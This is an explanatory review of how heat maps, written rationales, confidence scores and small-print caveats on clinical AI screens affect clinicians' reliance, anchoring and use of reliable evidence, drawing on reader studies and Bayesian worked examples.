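# Anchoring and Visual Salience in Clinical AI: How Heat Maps and Long Rationales Affect the Use of Reliable Information

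## What a clinician sees and how reliance is measured

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician an assessment or recommendation about a patient and leaves the decision to the clinician. Many of these systems now use artificial intelligence (AI), and they often show more than an answer. A chest X-ray tool may add a percentage and a coloured overlay, and a tool built on a language model may add a paragraph of reasons. These additions are meant to help the clinician judge whether to believe the answer. But a bright picture or a long, confident text can also distract the clinician from more useful information, such as a blood test result or a plain line of text giving the system's error rate.

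Suppose an elderly man arrives in an emergency department short of breath and too weak to stand, so a radiographer takes his chest X-ray in bed with a portable machine. Software processes the image before the doctor opens it. The screen shows "pneumonia, 87%" and a red patch over the lower part of the right lung. A paragraph beside the image explains that this area is denser than it should be, that its edges are blurred, and that the pattern is typical of infection. At the bottom, a line in small grey type reads "Performance is lower on portable X-rays."

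### The items on the screen

The word "pneumonia" is the AI advice, meaning the system's answer, not any explanation shown with it. It comes from a model trained on many X-rays on which radiologists had marked the findings.

The 87% is a confidence score, the number a model attaches to its answer. It can be read as an 87% chance that the man has pneumonia only if the model is calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches its observed accuracy. A calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its stated confidence is 80%. Hong, Hwang and colleagues (2023), in *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, tested a commercial chest X-ray product that gives scores from 0 to 100%, and they warn that its score does not properly reflect the probability that an abnormality is present.

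The red patch is a heat map (or saliency map), a coloured overlay marking the image regions that most influenced the model's output. In the product that Hong and colleagues tested, an overlay appears once the score reaches 15%, and its colour shows the score, red for high and blue for low. The colour therefore repeats the score, and only the location is new information, but a doctor who sees a high number and a red patch may feel that she has two pieces of evidence.

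A written rationale is a paragraph, usually generated by a language model, that gives reasons for the AI's advice. Its weak point is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model computed, however convincing it sounds. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, that after-the-fact explanations like this are approximations, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same prediction.

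A line of small print like this one comes from testing the system separately on different kinds of image, and there is evidence to support it. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) checked two commercial products against CT scans. For airspace disease, which includes the clouded lung of pneumonia, the first product had a specificity of 94.8% on standard films and 82.1% on portable ones. Specificity is the share of disease-free films that a system correctly leaves unflagged, so false alarms rose from about 5 to about 18 in every 100 disease-free films. For the second product, they rose from about 6 to about 14. All the patients came from one hospital and had needed a CT, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Both products gave more false alarms on portable films, which the researchers attribute mainly to poorer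 image quality.

The small print is therefore reliable information, meaning that it differs between cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. The man's temperature and blood results may be reliable information too. A red patch, however, can look just as red on a false alarm. One can calculate how much each item should count, but even before doing so, the small print may well be among the most useful items on the screen, although it is the least conspicuous.

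Why, then, did developers add the rest? Part of the answer is trust. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations, and they describe the opacity of current models as a major obstacle to adoption. Another part is error detection. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, a news report on one large experiment, gives a good example of the hope. The researchers had a model that really predicted age and presented it as a detector of pneumonia. Its heat maps lit up bone instead of lung, and a clinician who saw this ought to have become suspicious. (In the experiment the heat maps did not rescue the clinicians' accuracy.)

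The last reason to explain an AI's advice is accountability. According to Sánchez, a doctor may be liable for misdiagnosis if she follows wrong advice, or for disregarding information she had if she rejects correct advice. An explanation at least gives her something to check and record.

### Anchoring, automation bias and visual salience

Suppose the doctor accepts a diagnosis of pneumonia, but the man has heart failure. Her reasoning may have gone wrong in several ways, and each has its own name in the literature.

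Anchoring occurs when a value or answer seen early pulls later judgements towards it. The effect depends on having a starting point, so a referral note with "pneumonia?" written on it could anchor a clinician just as well as software could.

Automation bias is relying on an automated system's output, or on the absence of a prompt, instead of one's own checking. The source does matter here, because she skipped the comparison with last month's film on the grounds that a machine had already done the reading. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* separates errors of commission, where the user follows incorrect advice, from errors of omission, where the user fails to act because no prompt appeared. If the software had marked the lung but not a small rib fracture, and the doctor had then not looked at the ribs, that would be an error of omission. A joint statement by five radiology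 societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls the opposite failing algorithmic aversion.

Visual salience is the degree to which something on a screen draws the eye through colour, contrast, size or position. A doctor who thinks the software is unreliable and does not defer to it may still look at the red patch first, and may spend less time on the outline of the heart as a result. In the study by Hong and colleagues, five trainee radiologists found 66.8% of the abnormalities when the AI's findings appeared as heat maps and 63.9% when the same findings appeared as plain outlines. Hong and colleagues suggest that colour drew the trainees' attention, though they did not track eye movements.

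Anchoring concerns a starting value, automation bias concerns deference to a machine, and visual salience concerns attention. All three can lead a clinician to click "accept", so a log of decisions doesn't show which one occurred. To separate them, an experimenter has to vary one thing at a time: when the advice appears, who the reader thinks it came from, or how it looks. Sánchez describes an experiment that varied the apparent source, in which physicians received the same incorrect advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount under both labels. If this result holds up, a fair amount of what papers call automation bias is how people treat any advice when they are unsure.

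### Scoring reliance

Researchers often ask clinicians whether they trust a system, which is easy to do. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of measurement methods, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. A person may distrust a system and have to use it anyway, or trust it and make an error by following it. In medical imaging, 33 of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed explicitly measured trust or confidence, but only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including cases that the AI got wrong.

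Counting how often people agree with the AI is only slightly better than using a questionnaire. A doctor who accepts all of the AI's advice will agree with it 100% of the time, and if the system is accurate, she will even seem to perform well. To tell whether she accepts right advice and rejects wrong advice, a study must record both whether each piece of advice was right and whether she took it. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice.

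In an invented example, a doctor reads 100 X-rays and decides only whether each one shows pneumonia, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer. The AI is right on 80 X-rays and wrong on 20. The doctor reads them once with only the AI's answer on the screen and again, months later, with the heat map and rationale added.

| | Answer only | Answer with heat map and rationale |
|---|---|---|
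| Right advice, accepted | 68 | 74 |
| Right advice, rejected (underreliance) | 12 | 6 |
| Wrong advice, accepted (overreliance) | 6 | 12 |
| Wrong advice, rejected | 14 | 8 |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 82 | 82 |

Her accuracy is 82% both times, but with the explanations her errors on wrong advice doubled, from 6 in 20 to 12 in 20. The bottom row doesn't show this change. She became more willing to accept advice whether it was right or wrong, so she got six more patients right and six others wrong. The new errors may matter more than the ones she avoided, depending on what they lead to. Current research has the same problem. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies leave out over- and underreliance and report only whether the human and AI together did better than the human alone.

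Similar accuracy totals can hide a difference in real data as well. In the X-ray study by Hong and colleagues, the AI alone was accurate on 77.8% of films, and the trainees using it with the fullest display were accurate on 77.0%. But the AI caught 84.6% of the abnormal films and the trainees caught 71.5%, while the trainees raised far fewer false alarms. The trainees had rejected a lot of the AI's correct advice as well as its incorrect advice.

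The flat total in the invented table also depends on how often the AI errs. If the doctor's acceptance rates stay the same and the AI is right on 95 of 100 films, the version with explanations yields about 90 correct decisions, compared with 84 without them. If the AI is right on only 70, the version with explanations yields about 77, compared with 80.5. A study's average result therefore depends partly on the error rate its designers chose, which is a strong reason to ask for the four cells separately.

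One weakness remains. If the doctor accepts a wrong "pneumonia", she may have thought it was pneumonia before she saw the advice. Researchers deal with this by asking for an answer first, then showing the advice, then asking again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines overreliance in this stricter way: the first answer was right, the advice was wrong, and the person switched. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two summary scores:

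- Relative AI reliance = switches to right advice ÷ all cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right.
- Relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong.

Suppose our doctor, before seeing any advice, was right on 60 of the 80 films where the AI was right and on 16 of the 20 where it was wrong, for an unaided score of 76. With the bare answer, she switches to the AI's correct advice in 8 of the 20 cases (40%) where she was wrong and it was right, and keeps her own correct answer in 14 of the 16 (88%) where she was right and it was wrong. With the explanations, she does so in 14 of 20 (70%) and 8 of 16 (50%). Her score rises to 82 with either screen. But the number of patients she got wrong because of the advice is two with the bare answer and eight with the explanations, a fourfold rise that appeared as a doubling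 in the cruder table.

Asking people to commit to an answer first changes the task. The doctor in the emergency department saw the film and overlay together and was never asked for an initial answer. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of their 22 studies used a step-by-step protocol, and 20 of the 22 tested novices. For judgements on a numerical scale, researchers can also measure reliance with the weight of advice, which is the change from a person's first estimate to their final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice.

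### Reader studies and routine care

Researchers often plant the errors that fill the "wrong advice" rows, because real systems err too rarely or too unpredictably for a small experiment. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, once unaided and three times with what they believed was an AI program. The experimenters had actually chosen every result, and made 12 of them wrong. On films with cancer that the sham AI labelled normal, the radiologists failed to ask for a follow-up scan 2.7% of the time unaided, and between 20.7% and 33.0% of the time with the advice. When the advice was right, they did better than they had unaided.

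The same radiologists read the same films with and without the wrong advice, so this is good evidence that wrong advice causes errors, but poor evidence of how often that happens in hospitals. The rate of missed cancers is based on five radiologists reading four films, or 20 readings per session, so a single reading changes it by five percentage points. Half of the films showed cancer. The radiologists had no patient history or side view, and their mistakes would harm no one.

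The same caution applies to a better-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues. The share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez observes that the AI was simulated, that 12 of the 40 test cases carried wrong suggestions, far more than with systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences. At best, such a figure measures how readers perform when the advice is wrong. Estimating harm to actual patients also requires multiplying by how often the advice is wrong. If 4% of advice is wrong and doctors follow half of it, they follow wrong advice for 2 patients in 100.

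Even the conditional figure may not transfer to clinical practice, and it's hard to say whether it would rise or fall. *The "laboratory" effect* (2008) found that nine radiologists had read mammograms significantly better in the clinic than when they later read the same images in an experiment, which suggests that reader studies exaggerate error. On the other hand, Bernstein and colleagues think their radiologists were probably less tired than on a clinical shift, and heavy workload and time pressure make automation bias more likely. People may also become less vigilant when a system is nearly always right, and a short experiment can't reproduce that effect.

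Studies of routine care avoid the artificial setting of reader studies, but they don't show individual decisions. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which Sánchez summarises, nearly 106,000 women had their screening mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way by two radiologists. Screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and cancers appearing between screening rounds were no more frequent. This is far stronger evidence about patients than any reader study offers, but it doesn't show how often a radiologist dropped a correct opinion because of a wrong mark.

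Clinical records of agreement also don't show whether radiologists rely on an AI appropriately. In *Navigating the Spectrum*, a study of chest X-rays in clinical settings, the AI alone produced 1.7 times as many positive findings as the radiologists who were using it, so they were clearly rejecting many of its findings. Checking whether they were right to do so requires an independent test, such as a CT scan, which most patients with a chest X-ray never have.

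## How much weight each piece of information deserves

The emergency doctor has a pneumonia alert, a red patch, a paragraph of reasons and a line of small print about portable X-rays. To claim that the red patch crowded out the small print, one has to know how much each of them should have counted. Bayes' rule, the standard rule in probability for revising a belief when evidence arrives, supplies that figure. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

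odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence appears in patients with the disease, divided by how often it appears in patients without it. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and should not change the estimated probability of disease, however striking it looks.

### Working through the X-ray

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 30% of the elderly men who arrive in this state have pneumonia, which makes the odds 30 to 70, or 0.43. The AI has a sensitivity of 85%, meaning it flags 85% of the patients with pneumonia, and a specificity of 80%, so it also flags 20% of the patients without it. An alert therefore has a likelihood ratio of 85 ÷ 20, or 4.25, and raises the odds to 1.82, a probability of about 65%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 such men, the AI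 correctly flags 255 of the 300 who have pneumonia and wrongly flags 140 of the 700 who don't, so 255 of its 395 alerts, or about 65%, are correct.

Next the doctor looks at the heat map, and the red patch is in a plausible place. Suppose heat maps look this convincing on 80% of correct alerts and on 70% of false ones. The likelihood ratio is 80 ÷ 70, or 1.14, and the probability rises from about 65% to about 68%.

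Now suppose she does read the small print, and also knows that the AI's specificity on portable X-rays is only 60%. The AI flags 40% of patients without pneumonia, so the alert's likelihood ratio falls to 85 ÷ 40, or 2.125. The probability of pneumonia drops from 65% to about 48%.

| What the doctor takes into account | Odds of pneumonia | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.43 | 30% |
| Alert | 1.82 | 65% |
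| Alert and convincing heat map | 2.08 | 68% |
| Alert and specificity on portable X-rays | 0.91 | 48% |
| All three | 1.04 | 51% |

The small print should change her estimate by about 17 percentage points, and the picture by about three. The calculation excludes the 87% on the screen because nobody knows how much weight an uncalibrated score deserves.

If false alarms produced a convincing heat map only 20% of the time, the heat map would have a likelihood ratio of 4 and would deserve nearly as much weight as the alert. The assumption that portable films double the false alarms is easier to defend, because Ardalı Düzgün and colleagues found a larger proportional rise for both products, though both started from a much lower rate. The example also assumes that sensitivity stays the same on portable films. The line on the man's screen contains no number, so a doctor learns which way to adjust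 but not by how much.

The table gives a test for crowding out. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the small print lowers the probability by about 17 points whether the heat map is there (68% to 51%) or not (65% to 48%). If a doctor lowers her estimate by 17 points without the heat map but by only five with it, the heat map has crowded out the small print. Overrating the heat map is a separate error, since a doctor can give a red patch too much weight and still take full account of the small print. To tell the two errors apart, an experimenter needs four versions of the screen: one with both the heat map and the small print, one with only the heat map, one with only the small print, and one with neither.

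### What an explanation can add

A change in probability matters only if it could change what the doctor does. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines the value of a signal as how much it could reduce a person's expected loss if she used it optimally. Suppose our doctor treats for pneumonia at once when its probability is above 60%, and otherwise tests for heart failure first. The small print changes her plan, but the convincing heat map doesn't.

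An unconvincing heat map would also change her plan. In the example, it appears on 20% of correct alerts and 30% of false ones, a likelihood ratio of 0.67, which lowers the probability that the alert is correct from 65% to 55%. The heat map is therefore useful mainly on the quarter or so of alerts where it looks wrong. A red patch over the shoulder should lower her confidence in the alert more than one over the lung raises it.

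The subtitle of the same paper names another mistake, correlation neglect, which means treating overlapping signals as if they were independent. A doctor who treated the red patch as independent evidence as strong as the alert would multiply the odds by 4.25 twice and arrive at a probability of 89%.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) measures how much an explanation adds to the information in people's decisions. It uses a hypothetical ideal agent that draws the best possible conclusion from whatever it receives. The agent is given the decisions alone, then the same decisions with an explanation, and the measure is how much its score improves. In the paper's worked example, the explanations on their own added little to what the decisions already contained, while the underlying features of each case could have added a good deal. An explanation may still help a real person notice information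 she already had but overlooked.

It may also just make her agree more often. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalyses an earlier non-medical experiment that compared giving no explanation with three ways of showing one. Explanations improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong, as in the invented table of 100 X-rays. People followed the AI more than they should have, but this caused little of their loss in performance, which came more from difficulty telling good advice from bad.

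### Strength, weight and irrelevant detail

Doctors don't do this arithmetic at the bedside, and experts who combine evidence by intuition often do it badly. Griffin's *Intuitive Judgment and the Evaluation of Evidence* describes a 1965 study in which 29 clinical psychologists tried to identify psychotic patients from a personality test. Adding up four of the test's scales predicted better than the best psychologist did.

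Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that one common pattern of error arises because people respond to the strength of evidence and neglect its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, and weight is how much one should trust it. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, gives the example of a letter of recommendation, where the letter's warmth is its strength and the writer's credibility is its weight. Readers become overconfident when a glowing letter comes from someone who barely knows the candidate, and underconfident when a lukewarm letter comes from a very good judge.

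A coin example shows the same thing with exact numbers. Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and you have to work out which side. Three heads in three tosses make heads 77% likely to be the favoured side. Nineteen heads in 33 tosses look much less impressive, but they make it 88% likely, because there are five more heads than tails instead of three. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990), an earlier report on the same research, says that people in experiments of this type overestimated the probability when the sample was small and lopsided, and underestimated it when the sample was large and moderately uneven.

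The theory has held up in part. Antoniou, Harrison and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2015 and found the same pattern. But after they adjusted for participants' attitudes to risk, the participants' conclusions were too weak at every sample size. People do seem to give sample size too little weight, but it is less certain that small samples make them overconfident.

On the emergency doctor's screen, "87%" is about the strength of the evidence, and the small print about portable films is about its weight. This is an extrapolation, because nobody in these experiments was reading an X-ray. However, Griffin and Tversky (2002), in *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, a reprint of their 1992 paper, cite earlier findings of overconfidence among physicians. They name weather forecasters as an exception, because forecasters soon find out whether it rained, but emergency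 doctors often never learn whether an alert was right.

Irrelevant detail may also weaken the influence of good evidence, which psychologists call the dilution effect. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported in 1981 that people made less extreme predictions about a person when given useless facts along with a useful one. This is close to crowding out as defined above, because the useful fact stays the same but has less influence. A paragraph about blurred edges could dilute the small print in this way if blurred edges are as common on false alarms as on correct ones.

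One explanation is that people assume whatever someone tells them is relevant. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* argues that this assumption accounts for part of the dilution effect, and reports an experiment in which positive or negative facts about a product had less influence when the researchers added uninformative ones. A doctor might reasonably assume that if the developers put a paragraph on the screen, they meant her to use it.

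But useless detail does not always dilute a prediction. Peters and Rothbart's *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect* reports two experiments in which the outcome depended on how well the detail fitted the category. An irrelevant fact weakens the prediction if it makes a person seem less typical of a group, and can strengthen it if it makes them seem more typical. Written rationales tend to describe what is typical of the diagnosis ("the pattern is typical of infection"), so on this account they may add to the alert's influence even if they carry no information.

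*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* disputes the standard interpretation of the dilution effect. Most earlier studies compared one judgement with another, which showed that useless evidence made a difference but not which judgement was wrong. This study used simple visual stimuli and asked people for likelihood ratios, so the researchers could check each answer against the correct one. Because the interpretation is disputed, the dilution effect is a weak basis for predicting what long rationales will do, though it is still a reason to test them.

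### Vivid information and brain images

Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross argued in 1980 that vivid information, which is concrete, emotionally rich and easy to picture, influences people more than it should. The claim is plausible, and some writers treat it as settled. *Beyond the Obvious*, a study of how people process such information, says that vivid material has too much weight in judgement and cites several supporting experiments.

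Taylor and Thompson reviewed the evidence in 1982 and found little support for a general effect of vividness. In *Examining the Vividness Controversy*, Kisielius and Sternthal (1986) reported that vividness often made no difference to people's attitudes, sometimes made them more favourable and sometimes less. They suggested that vivid material brings more thoughts to mind, so its effect depends on whether those thoughts are favourable. A red patch on a heat map could therefore work against the AI if it reminds the doctor of times she has seen red patches where nothing was wrong. More than 30 years after the first review, Blondé and Girandola (2016) still described the effects as elusive in the title of their meta-analysis, *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*.

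The best-known evidence about pictures concerns brain scans. *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) reports three experiments in which people read articles summarising brain research. Readers rated the scientific reasoning more highly when a brain image accompanied the article than when it came with a bar graph, a more abstract map of brain activation or no picture. The finding may not apply directly to heat maps, which are also coloured areas on a scan, because the experiments tested pictures accompanying articles.

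The effect did not replicate well. Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013), in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, ran ten replications with nearly 2,000 participants, pooled them with the original data, and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence. *Are we now blasé about brain scans?* (BPS Research Digest, 2013) notes that the popular press had often repeated the original finding by then.

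The British Psychological Society's note on the brain-image experiments also mentions earlier research in which merely referring to neuroscience data led people to judge findings to be of higher quality. Weisberg and colleagues (2008) are usually cited for this effect. The ten replications tested images, not jargon, so they don't challenge the result about wording. If anything, this is a reason to shift some suspicion from the heat map to the technical-sounding paragraph beside it.

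These findings don't rule out an effect on a clinician's screen. The readers of those articles had one argument to rate and plenty of time, whereas a doctor has a few seconds to look at several items. A picture that persuades no one may still keep her from looking at something else. But the vividness literature doesn't show that a colourful heat map will outweigh a blood test, and establishing that would need separate experiments with heat maps.

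### Physicians with contradictory evidence in front of them

Clinicians can neglect good evidence even when the screen shows no heat map or rationale. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with a total of 223 physicians, who had on average more than ten years' experience. Each physician imagined treating an invented disease with an unproven drug. They read that an AI had classified every patient as having either high or low sensitivity to the drug.

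The physicians then saw 60 patients one at a time, 30 with each label. For each patient, they saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The drug had the same effect in both groups, so the labels were worthless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
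|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients given the drug | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients given the drug | 56% | 37% |
| Rated effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Rated effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the physicians withheld a useful drug from almost half of the patients labeled "lowly sensitive". They rated the drug's effectiveness nearly correctly for those patients but overrated it by about 20 points for the other group. In the second experiment, the drug did nothing, but the physicians rated it as moderately effective or better for all patients.

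The evidence in the first experiment was harder to interpret than it sounds. The physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so more of those patients recovered. At the average rates in the table, about 19 of 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of 30 in the other group. A rough count of recoveries would have seemed to confirm the label. To see that the label was misleading, a physician had to compare only the treated patients in each group, who recovered 70% of the time under both labels. She also had little basis for judging how "highly sensitive" patients did without the drug, because she left only about three of them untreated.

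That excuse is much weaker in the second experiment, where the expected number of recoveries was 21 of 30 under both labels and untreated patients did as well as treated ones. A typical physician left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still rated the drug 47. Physicians who used the drug more also tended to rate it higher. This fits the idea that their own choices had shaped what they saw, but the correlation can't prove it.

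Seeing the outcomes did not make the physicians reject the AI either. At the end of the first experiment, they rated the reliability of its classification at 3.65 out of 5 on average. Vinas and colleagues did not ask for ratings beforehand, so trust may have fallen somewhat, and they did not ask for any in the second experiment. Physicians' ratings of the AI did not predict how often they gave the drug.

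It is unclear how far this applies to a hospital, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease, had no patient histories, and had no reason to think the classification was untested. Vinas and colleagues accept that following the label may have been sensible under those conditions, since doctors learn to respect established protocols. That reasoning justifies the physicians' decisions to treat better than it justifies their ratings of the drug's effect, which they gave after watching it fail.

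The experiments also can't show that the AI label caused the neglect, because every physician saw labels and all the labels came from an AI. In 2025 the same team had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, with a classification it had not presented as an AI's. No physician saw an explanation, so the results don't show whether a heat map or a rationale makes the neglect worse. The experiments do establish that useful evidence can appear on the screen 60 times in a row and have little effect on what doctors believe.

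### Three ways to lose reliable information

In the simplest case, the doctor never looks at the small print. Griffin adapts a baseball saying: "you can't count what you don't notice". He also cites research in which people credited eye-catching individuals with more influence than others who had behaved in the same way. If the red patch holds the doctor's gaze until she clicks "accept", the small print has no effect and she stays at 68%. An eye tracker can at least show whether her gaze reached the line.

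A doctor can also read the line of small print and give it too little weight. We can express this by raising the factor by which the evidence multiplies the odds to a power between 0 and 1, where 1 means full weight and 0 means none. The line should halve the odds of pneumonia. At a power of one quarter, it multiplies them by only 0.84, and a doctor who has also seen the convincing heat map estimates a 64% chance of pneumonia when she should estimate 51%. Her estimate is close to that of a doctor who never saw the line, so an observer can rarely tell from their final decisions which of them read it. An experimenter can separate the two problems by making sure that every doctor reads the line and then measuring how much it changes their estimates.

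Underweighting is the more likely explanation for the physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, who learned each outcome right after making their decision. It is even more likely in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, where volunteers classified simulated tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. The AI's label appeared directly above the sample. For one mixture of cells the label was always wrong, and anyone could see this by looking at the cells, but the volunteers adopted the AI's error. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found, with a similar task, that it can help to make people aware that the AI is fallible.

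Finally, the doctor may run out of time. Suppose she has two minutes for this patient's film, and the written rationale takes 40 seconds to read. She may judge everything she reads correctly and still never open last month's film, which would have shown that the shadow in the right lung is old. This can happen even if the rationale is correct and not especially persuasive, as long as she reads it first. Last month's film may not be on the AI's screen, in which case tracking her eyes there wouldn't show that she skipped it. An experiment that gives its readers unlimited time would also miss the problem.

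## Anchoring on the AI's answer

A doctor can also neglect reliable information because she saw something else first. The emergency doctor saw "Pneumonia, 87%" on her screen before she looked at the man's lungs, so she read the film with that answer in mind.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated anchoring with an irrelevant number. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people whose wheel stopped at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

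The wheel's number had no connection with the United Nations, so any effect it had on people's answers was a mistake. Anchoring on AI is difficult to study mainly because an AI's answer usually does carry information about the patient, so a doctor who moves towards it may be right to do so.

### Adjusting too little, or recalling what fits

Tversky and Kahneman attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment. In their account, people start from the anchor, move in the direction that seems right, and stop too soon. The anchor can also be a person's own partial calculation. In one experiment, they gave high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. The median estimate was 2,250 among students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The right answer is 40,320. Presumably, both groups multiplied the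 first few numbers and then adjusted too little from the result.

The main rival explanation is selective accessibility, which Strack and Mussweiler (1997) proposed in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect*. Someone asked whether the percentage is above or below 65 considers whether it could be 65 and recalls facts that fit. Those facts are still fresh when she makes her own estimate, which ends up too close to 65. If this is right, thinking of facts that don't fit should reduce the anchor's effect. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this with experts in a real-world setting and found that an anchor had less effect on those who listed arguments against it.

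Both explanations predict estimates that lean towards the anchor, so final answers alone can't easily distinguish them. In *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring Effect*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) also tracked people's eyes. In their first experiment, with 97 participants, people given an anchor spent about a fifth less time looking at the relevant material when estimating prices or quantities. In their second, with 31 participants, people answered more slowly and had larger pupils, both signs of effort, when the anchor was further from the truth. Yu and colleagues conclude that people search selectively and also adjust too little.

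The evidence on effort is the more convincing half. People with an anchor had just answered a higher-or-lower question about the same item, so they may have needed less time simply because they had already started thinking about it. The anchor made no significant difference to estimates of the price of toilet paper, which Yu and colleagues attributed to participants' familiarity with it.

A doctor can't adjust by degrees from one diagnosis to another, because there is no scale running from pneumonia to heart failure. Insufficient adjustment can still affect a number attached to the diagnosis. If she starts at 87% and lowers it because the film is portable, she may stop at 75% when the evidence supports about 50%. If this is how anchoring works, a higher score on the screen should leave her with a higher estimate, and more time should help her move further from the score. This account doesn't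 predict which parts of the film she will examine.

Selective accessibility applies directly to a named disease. A doctor who reads "pneumonia" has a hypothesis to test, so she notices the shadow at the base of the lung and remembers the man's cough, but she doesn't ask about swollen ankles. She should then recall more evidence for pneumonia than for heart failure. Extra time should help only if she spends it considering heart failure. The disease name should also matter more than the stated probability, since even "pneumonia, 30%" would start her looking for signs of infection. All of this is extrapolation, because the experiments behind both accounts mostly used numbers as anchors.

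### Measuring the pull

Researchers usually measure the influence of advice on a numerical estimate with the weight of advice, which *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* describes:

weight of advice = (final − first) ÷ (advice − first)

Suppose a doctor puts a patient's risk at 30%, the AI gives 50%, and she settles on 42%. She moved 12 points out of a possible 20, so the weight she gave the AI's advice is 0.6. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

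The formula breaks down if her first estimate is also 50%, because it then divides by zero. It can also give values outside the range from 0 to 1. If she overshoots the advice and ends at 55%, the weight is 25 ÷ 20, or 1.25. If she moves away from it to 25%, the weight is −0.25. Some researchers replace such values with 1 and 0, which hides how far people went. Others use a normalised version that always stays between 0 and 1:

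normalised weight = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The vertical bars mean that only the size of each difference counts, not its direction.

| Final estimate (first 30, advice 50) | Weight of advice | Normalised weight |
|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 55 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 25 | −0.25 | 0.17 |

The normalised version solves one problem, but it makes a doctor who moves away from the advice, as in the bottom row, seem to have followed it slightly. If she and the AI both say 50% and she then changes her estimate to 40%, her normalised weight is 0.5, although she can't have moved towards the advice. Any study in which people's answers vary at random will therefore produce some values near the middle of the scale.

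### How much movement is sensible

A positive weight doesn't prove bias, because averaging two opinions is often a good idea. As Yaniv (2012) explains, an average of several sources has less random error than the individual sources do. If the doctor and the AI are equally accurate and make unrelated errors, the best weight for the AI's estimate is 0.5. If one of them is more accurate, the best weight is

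(doctor's typical error)² ÷ [(doctor's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the doctor's typical error is 15 points and the AI's is 10, this gives 225 ÷ 325, or 0.69. Averaging helps less when their errors are related, as they often are, because the same blurred film can mislead both the doctor and the AI.

By this standard, people tend to move too little towards advice. They typically go about 30% of the way, according to research cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026). *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, a paper on how people revise estimates, notes that they would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. People may give more weight to advice from software. *Stuck on Suggestions* also cites an average of about 54% among general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk.

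Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects to calling reliance on an AI's answer a bias. He discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters told the workers that the AI was 85% accurate, gave them practice trials in which it was, and then reduced its accuracy to 58% in the test. Workers who followed its errors had good reason to trust it. Collins argues that using information isn't biased just because the information turns out to be wrong, and that people more often err by departing too far from good predictions.

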